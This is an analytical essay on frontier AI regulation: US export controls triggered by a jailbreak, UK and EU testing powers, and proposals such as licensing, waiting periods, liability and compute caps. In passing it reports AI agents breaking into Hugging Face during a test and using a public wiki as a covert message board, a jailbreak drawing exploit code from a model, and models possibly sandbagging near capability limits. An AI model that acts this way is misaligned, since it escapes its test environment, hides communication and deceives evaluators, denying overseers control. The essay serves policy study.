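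The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described the evidence. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration code.

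The administration described a much more serious problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities.

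Anthropic's retests show that the tasks in Amazon's report required no special ability, but they don't settle this disagreement, because the technique might also unlock abilities that weaker models lack. To find out, testers would have to use it on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its account doesn't describe such a test. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic, and dozens of them called the controls misguided.

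On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the Commerce Department wrote four days later that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

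CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after this change, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the researchers' view counts against the original order, because the Commerce Department had acted on the belief that the old safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. The company describes some of these promises as existing practice and others as its own new proposals. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they were a condition of redeploying the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment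 of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His use of "approve" is surprising because the administration says it does not license models.

### When is a jailbreak serious enough?

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four points:

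- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort someone needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first point. The administration would presumably score it high on the first two. With a shared scale, the two sides would still have disagreed, but they would have known which test to run next. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models that a high score might take off the market, so a government would have good reason to set the cut-off itself.

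### Could Anthropic have fought the order?

The Commerce Department has not published its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it probably sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Until June, it had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

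When a customer abroad uses Fable 5, the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered the remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its supporters doubted whether existing law covered it. The government's other argument is that a model's answers can be controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyberweapon. That argument is more plausible, but it justifies a ban on all foreign use only if the safeguards fail to stop such answers.

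According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, it is unlikely that officials could have put the models themselves on the list of controlled items, because the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. Tech Policy Press describes how far export law applies to hosted models as unsettled, so the next company to receive such a letter won't know whether it could win.

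### Is this licensing in practice?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. It showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it then limited the launch to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. OpenAI's announcement did not link the request to any test score or threshold. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

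Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (2026), published in Lawfare in October, described the result as licensing in all but name. He had made the full argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that officials now set the standard a model must meet, decide who gets it early and say when the public may have it. After what happened to Anthropic, a company can hardly treat a government request as optional.

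Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits. The administration could, for instance, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, without anyone else finding out.

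Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August. Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, may see it, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Conner's October article lists questions this leaves open, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. If it did, AISI would lose its early access to American models.

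The administration says the framework is voluntary. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) summarises the framework's stated aim as balancing American leadership in AI with growing concern about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Sacks defended the export controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that he said had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

The administration describes the June order accurately, but Conner is right about the two releases, since the public could not use GPT-5.6, or regain access to Fable 5, until officials agreed. However, two cases in one summer are weak evidence of a permanent system. While the framework stays secret, outsiders can't check whether later models have needed the same consent.

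Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes the narrower criticism that the June 12 order followed no formal testing process and applied no agreed threshold. It calls the result the worst version of licensing, because it is arbitrary and comes after the release. This criticism is hard to answer, since a company can prepare for a known test but not for a competitor's phone call to the Treasury.

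### Britain can test but not block

AISI depends on developers' consent to test their models. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch and had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November before OpenAI released it. If AISI finds a serious problem, it can tell the developer and perhaps the public, but it has no legal power to delay the release. AISI published its Zero Energy results only after GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the US and China, but describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

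The British government has resisted calls to require independent tests of advanced AI models. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC on December 6 that he opposed such a law. He thinks Britain could achieve little alone, because frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and might lose access to new technology (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said the law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). The interview followed a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister.

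One argument for compulsory testing is that AISI depends on developers' goodwill. Developers that are falling behind competitors, or that suspect the results will be bad, have the most reason to stop cooperating, and their models most need testing. Some developers also say they would accept a law. While complying with the June 12 order, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute made the process transparent and fair.

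Reynolds's worry about access is reasonable for a medium-sized market. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice, which normally requires outside evaluation, but they have much more to lose by leaving the EU than by leaving Britain. However, staying out of regulation did not protect Britain's access in June, when the American order cut off British users along with all other foreigners, and this weakens his argument. A British law that accepted the evaluations companies already prepare for the EU would also give them little reason to leave.

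### What the European Commission can order

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a German article, sets out its main powers:

- **Article 91:** demand documents and information from the company.
- **Article 92:** evaluate the model, or have others do so, and require the company to provide access.
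- **Article 93:** order the company to meet its duties or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Article 101:** impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission can fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, so a developer can't avoid a bad result simply by keeping testers out.

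Companies in the EU have more protection than Anthropic had in June. Before the Commission issues an order under Article 93, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, and the Commission may make these binding. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine.

The AI Office also has help judging the evidence. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose work includes model testing. Employees of AI companies can report suspected violations through a secure whistleblower tool.

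The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, most of them not already in informal contact with the office. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

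OpenAI and Anthropic came under more pressure in September. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but would not say when it received the report. The date matters because Article 55 forbids undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

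By October 9 the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the summer's break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, urged developers to release new models only after successful safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny, citing an October 14 Euronews report, reports that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. It also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

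As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers still dispute whether the Act covers these two cases, and the Commission has so far used only its mildest powers in them.

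### Which decisions can be traced to a test?

The order of June 12 is the clearest case of a government acting on a test result. Anthropic and Sacks disagree about how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, but both say it prompted the order. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, reported the jailbreak after the government's own red-teaming had not stopped the launch. The jailbreak may not have been the only motive. GPT-5.5 could produce the same demonstration and stayed on sale, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order.

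CAISI's tests of the new safeguards probably helped to end the controls, but this is an inference. Anthropic described the tests and Lutnick mentioned an analysis, but neither said which result persuaded the Commerce Department. The link between the June 2 order and Mythos Preview is also an inference. Press accounts trace the order to the hacking abilities that Anthropic reported in the model in April, and the timing and subject fit, but the order does not mention the model. For GPT-5.6, only the sequence of events is known. OpenAI showed officials what the models could do, and the officials then asked it to limit the launch.

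Britain has no comparable case, because AISI's findings do not feed into any official decision on whether to allow a release. In Europe, the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents during tests rather than test results. No test was meant to measure whether an agent would break into Hugging Face. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra since September and is testing both, so the Commission may soon have results from an EU body to act on.

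## What other rules for advanced AI have been proposed?

In June 2026, American officials forced one developer to withdraw its two best models and asked another to limit a launch, without publishing a test, a threshold or a way to appeal. Most proposals for new rules would replace such improvised decisions with a settled procedure. They disagree about what should trigger the procedure and who should decide. They also differ widely in how much they rely on test results, which matters because those results are often uncertain.

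### A licence before release

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made an early case for licensing. It called for safety standards, a duty to register frontier models and report on them to a regulator, and powers to make developers comply, which might include requiring a licence to develop or release a model. Under such a scheme, the maker of the poison chatbot would have to send the regulator its red-team results and get approval before launching.

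Supporters often compare this with the approval of medicines. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also compared it with the regulation of cars and aeroplanes. He wanted a testing body like the American aviation regulator, with the power to block or reverse a release.

The comparison with drug approval works for the burden of proof, since a drug company must show that its product is safe enough before anyone may sell it. It works less well for the evidence. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular reaction, the true rate among similar patients is probably below 0.1 per cent. The next 3,000 patients will be much like the first, and none of them will be trying to make the drug fail, but the next 3,000 users of a chatbot may include someone who has just read about a new jailbreak. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may give its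 model new tools every month. And unlike a drug in storage, an AI model can do harm before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a licence that covered only release would have come too late.

Licensing depends on tests more heavily than most of the other proposals do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 models a year need a licence and two of them are dangerous. The test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and fails 10 per cent of harmless ones. In an average year the regulator blocks 1.6 dangerous models and 4.8 harmless ones, so three out of four refusals are mistakes. A dangerous model still gets a licence about every two and a half years.

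Opponents conclude that licensing would give officials great power over a question they can't answer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, concedes much of this. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down, and he thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of the science. He would still leave them to the government, because companies can't be expected to weigh the risks of their own products in the public's interest. This is a good reason for the government to decide, but it doesn't make the decisions more accurate. A company relying on the same test would make the same mistakes and would also have a reason to approve borderline cases.

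### Outside assessors in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the main frontier AI bill in Congress, would license the organisations that check developers. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its duties grow with the size of the company. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, a "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures over the same period are $5 billion and $10 billion. The revenue figure for large developers is much lower than the $500 million a year in California's SB 53, so a well-funded laboratory would count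 as large soon after it began to sell anything, but not before.

*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bill that would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report safety incidents. The largest would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to continuously assess their governance, monitoring and mitigation. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, license the verifiers and evaluate the incident reports. The bill would thus provide minimum standards and an agency that can revise them, both of which Americans for Responsible Innovation found missing from SB 53.

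Outside assessors face the same measurement problems as a company's own staff. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and adds that experts agree on little about the main risks or how they might arise. A law could therefore require companies to pay for tests that nobody knows how to run well.

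However, an assessor can learn some of the most useful things without measuring a model's abilities. A verifier with access to a company's records could notice a lapse like the one in Anthropic's classifiers, or check whether the company had run the tests it promised. Because the bill directs verifiers to examine monitoring and governance, poor tests of dangerous abilities would weaken it less than they would weaken a licensing scheme.

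Fathom, a nonprofit that has long promoted independent verification and accepts no money from AI developers, welcomed the FRONTIER Act. In June, a safety group had complained that an earlier draft by two of the bill's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January.

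### Amodei's plan of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive published an outline for a stricter law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
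- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, among others.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much stronger new model could not help to develop later models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
- The law would moderate how fast AI abilities advance across the whole industry.

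Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, which addresses the complaint that a licence like those for medicines comes too late. Amodei also wants a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models builds the next with less and less human involvement. All the leading companies already use AI in their research. Amodei wants to keep people involved in the process and leave time for checks before each new model is used to build others.

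A waiting period before researchers can use a new model would delay progress by less than its length suggests. Suppose a new model takes 120 days to develop today, and each model doubles the speed of research on the next. Without a waiting period, four models take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, or 225 days in all. With a 60-day wait, researchers keep using the older model until the new one is available to them, so the four models take 120, 90, 60 and 30 days, or 300 in all. Three 60-day waits therefore add only 75 days. But the wait matters more as research speeds up. It increases the development time of the second model by half and doubles that of the third and fourth.

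More detailed forecasts also predict modest delays. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He describes his estimate as highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, at about four months. They used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their estimate doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

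Gould and Bostock object that this wait would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei had earlier argued would be beneficial. But the wait is only one of his five elements, and the agency in charge could lengthen it substantially. Even a few months might be enough to find and fix a particular fault, such as Mythos Preview's habit of writing notes to an imaginary reviewer.

The trigger for the wait is a bigger weakness, because someone has to measure whether a model has "significantly greater capabilities". If testers fail to bring out a model's abilities, its developer might use it to work on its successor immediately. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the wait apply to every new frontier model, whatever its scores. Companies would dislike having to hold back minor updates, but the start of the wait would then depend on a date that anyone can check.

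Anthropic has begun a voluntary version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve later ones. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to delay full automation by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps to it as AI takes over more of the research. He thinks postponing the training run would add only two or three days of delay, because other research continues in the meantime.

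### Private assessors with a government licence

Both the FRONTIER Act and Amodei's plan would let officials license private organisations to carry out assessments that agencies may not have the staff for. The government would say what an assessment must establish, and the licensed organisations would decide how to establish it and compete for customers. An assessor that did bad work could lose its licence. This approach is attractive because tests go out of date within months, and a private firm can change its methods faster than a ministry can change a regulation.

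Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, cites credit rating agencies as a cautionary precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that graded their securities, and many shaky securities got top grades. Lorica, who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation with a long tradition of testing how products fail. American regulators had officially recognised the leading rating agencies, so a licence does not guarantee that an assessor will be honest.

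The licensing office could re-test some of the models itself. If it picked one in five at random, an assessor that had wrongly passed three models would have about an even chance (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup> = 49 per cent) of having at least one of them re-examined. That would deter carelessness, provided the office's own test could expose the mistake. If it couldn't, nobody could tell a lenient assessor from a strict one whose clients had safe models, and developers would have every reason to choose the cheaper one. Changing who pays the assessor, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, would weaken the incentive to be lenient.

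### RAND's models for enforcing security

Any rule about releasing a model is much less effective if someone steals the weights. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), by RAND researchers, examines how seven American compliance schemes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, make companies protect themselves. The schemes worked less well when they lacked a capable body in charge, clear requirements, penalties or a way to check compliance. SB 53 lacks both set requirements and routine checks.

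Mitch and colleagues then sketched three schemes for AI developers and compared them with self-regulation:

| Approach | What a developer risks by falling short | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Penalties, or suspension of its operations | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Its government customers | Medium | Medium | Moderate |
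| Certification by an industry body | Its certificate and some of its reputation | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Only what the market takes away | Low | Low | None |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. Under the strictest scheme, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department. A developer would register its model, assess itself and receive a risk tier. It would then submit a security plan for approval. Inspectors would visit, and government specialists would try to break into the developer's systems.

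Those break-in attempts are ordinary security red-teaming, which is better established than testing models. Lorica, despite his general caution, calls security for the training environment the least controversial of the proposals he surveyed. Defending a company against foreign intelligence services is expensive, which could keep small developers out. Mitch and colleagues would limit the cost by matching the requirements to the risk and to what a company can manage. The narrow scope is harder to fix, because a developer could secure its weights perfectly and still sell a chatbot that explains how to make a poison.

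### Liability and insurance

Under liability law, a court steps in only after someone is hurt. It decides whether the developer took reasonable care, and test results are part of the evidence. If a red team had warned the chatbot's maker about the past-tense trick and the company had launched anyway, the victims would have a strong case. A company that expects to pay for such harm has a reason to prevent it without an official telling it how.

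Liability can also discourage companies from looking for flaws, which is one reason to combine it with a legal duty to test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a safety law should leave liability intact, so that a company that obeys the law can still be sued. Both men think liability alone can't ensure safety.

A developer may have too little financial reason to prevent rare catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm to the world is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk, although spending up to $1 billion a year would be worthwhile for the world.

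Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed as a partial remedy that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a company pays for the larger risk while it still has money. Courts would then have to estimate how close the accident came to disaster, and experts may disagree about that as much as they do about test results.

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay every year for a distant risk and give insurers a reason to inspect them. But Lorica doubts that insurers could set a price with so little history to go on. If 20 developers each bought insurance for five years and no catastrophe occurred, an insurer would have 100 company-years without a loss. From that record it could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3 per cent. A yearly risk of one in 50 would fit the record, and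 so would one in 10,000. For $10 billion of cover, the fair premium would be $200 million in the first case and $1 million in the second. Good tests would help to narrow this range.

For ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, insurers would soon have many claims to learn from. Courts would still have to divide the blame between the model's developer and the business that built a product on it. That is difficult, but courts already do it for other products with several makers.

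### Slowing down or stopping

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies asked the US government in an open letter to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories included senior executives and wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The letter did not ask for a slowdown yet. OpenAI supported the idea of building the tools in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

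David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's approval (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). The usual answer is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither did (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Anthropic gave much the same reason for loosening its own policy in February. Sacks still has a point about small steps, since Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait without anyone's permission. A year-long pause would be harder for a company with rivals a few months behind.

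A binding slowdown also needs a definition of what must stop. Lorica asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would prohibit a coding agent from tidying up training code, or from running experiments and choosing the best results. Engineers do both every day, and without a clear definition an inspector could not tell whether a company had broken the law.

Lawmakers could instead limit what AI models can do. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Such limits target something close to what the law is meant to prevent, but they rely heavily on tests. Testers would have to measure ability accurately near the limit, where a model might also have the most reason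 to underperform deliberately.

A limit on computing power avoids that problem. In California, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 8, 2026. From April 2027 it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may spend on frontier research, and would impose a waiting period like Amodei's. Both numbers are still blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsoring organisations, but they found several ways round it:

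- The limits cover only models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a company could do its research with smaller ones, which better methods keep making more capable.
- Each developer may choose how to count operations, and would naturally choose the method that gives the lowest share.
- A start-up could do the research with a large developer's model and pass on what it learned.
- Outsiders would not have to verify the companies' figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

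Removing the exemption for smaller models would close the worst of these gaps. The others are accounting problems, and inspectors have more experience checking accounts than measuring intelligence.

Some critics want to go much further. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop instead of slowing slightly. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. He believes learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has.

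Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first and the world would lose the benefits in the meantime. The disagreement over a pause is largely about how long safety research will take. A domestic slowdown might provide a year or two, but only an international agreement could provide ten, and China and the United States would each need to detect cheating by the other. So far the two countries have agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents.

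### The case against new rules

Lorica prefers to apply existing laws to particular uses of AI, sector by sector. A bank that uses a chatbot to refuse loans already has to obey lending law, and the bank's regulator knows the subject. This works well for systems below the frontier, but less well for a model that helps someone grow a pathogen or breaks out of its test environment, because no sector regulator is responsible for either. The export controls of June 2026 were also existing law, and they gave Anthropic neither a known standard nor a clear way to object.

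Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms. To avoid this, the proposals in Congress and California set thresholds high enough to exempt nearly everyone. The largest developers would face real costs, but hiring a verifier is a small expense for a company that has spent $10 billion on AI. Delays may harm them and their customers more, particularly if a regulator wrongly blocks a useful medical model.

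American rules might allow Chinese developers to catch up. To prevent this, Amodei would combine regulation with tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection against theft and distillation. This reply is persuasive for a 90-day wait but much weaker for a slowdown of several years, as Lifland's own plan acknowledges, because export controls would have to hold for all that time.

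*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. In September he had already described the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major companies, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) makes a sharper charge, arguing that big business doesn't need to capture these regulations because it originated them. One reason for suspicion, noted by Scientific American, is that Anthropic's June call for a pause mechanism came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

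The details of the proposals partly answer the charge of self-interest. The FRONTIER Act would impose its heaviest duties on the companies asking for rules, and Amodei's plan would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs. But a rule that slows every company equally would also benefit the leading companies by preserving their lead. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks it foolish to claim that no regulation is needed and equally unwise to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. That seems right. The companies' motives are a reason to have someone else write the thresholds, but they are weak evidence about whether thresholds are necessary.

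**One national rule.** Many opponents of state laws want Congress to override them so that developers don't have to follow 50 different sets of rules. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden them for three years. Anthropic's position has changed. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted that a federal law could replace state rules on the specific safety functions it covered, but in November Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. The argument for uniformity is weaker than it sounds while California, New York and Illinois have nearly the same law, but it would become stronger if SB 27 passed in California alone.

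Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

### Which proposals need reliable tests?

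A legislature that acts in 2027 will have to choose among these proposals while the tests are still poor, which would weaken some proposals much more than others.

| Proposal | What it needs tests for | If the tests are unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | Deciding every application | Works badly: the regulator blocks harmless models and approves dangerous ones |
| Mandatory outside testing | Finding dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Works in part: outsiders can still check records, monitoring and promises |
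| Licensed private assessors | Reaching a verdict, and exposing lenient assessors | Works badly: developers can choose a lenient assessor unnoticed |
| Waiting period | Identifying a much stronger model | Works if every new model has to wait, though the checks made during the wait suffer |
| Government security standards | Checking defences against theft | Works: security testing is better established, but it does not prevent misuse |
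| Liability | Showing whether the developer took care | Works for ordinary harms that a court can trace, but not for catastrophes |
| Compulsory insurance | Setting the premium | Works for common harms; for catastrophes the premium is a guess |
| Limit on AI's ability | Measuring how close a model is to the limit | Works badly, unless the limit is set far below the danger |
| Cap on research computing | Nothing | Works if inspectors can verify how companies use their chips |
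| Existing law only | Little, except as evidence in court | Works as well as before, mostly after the harm |
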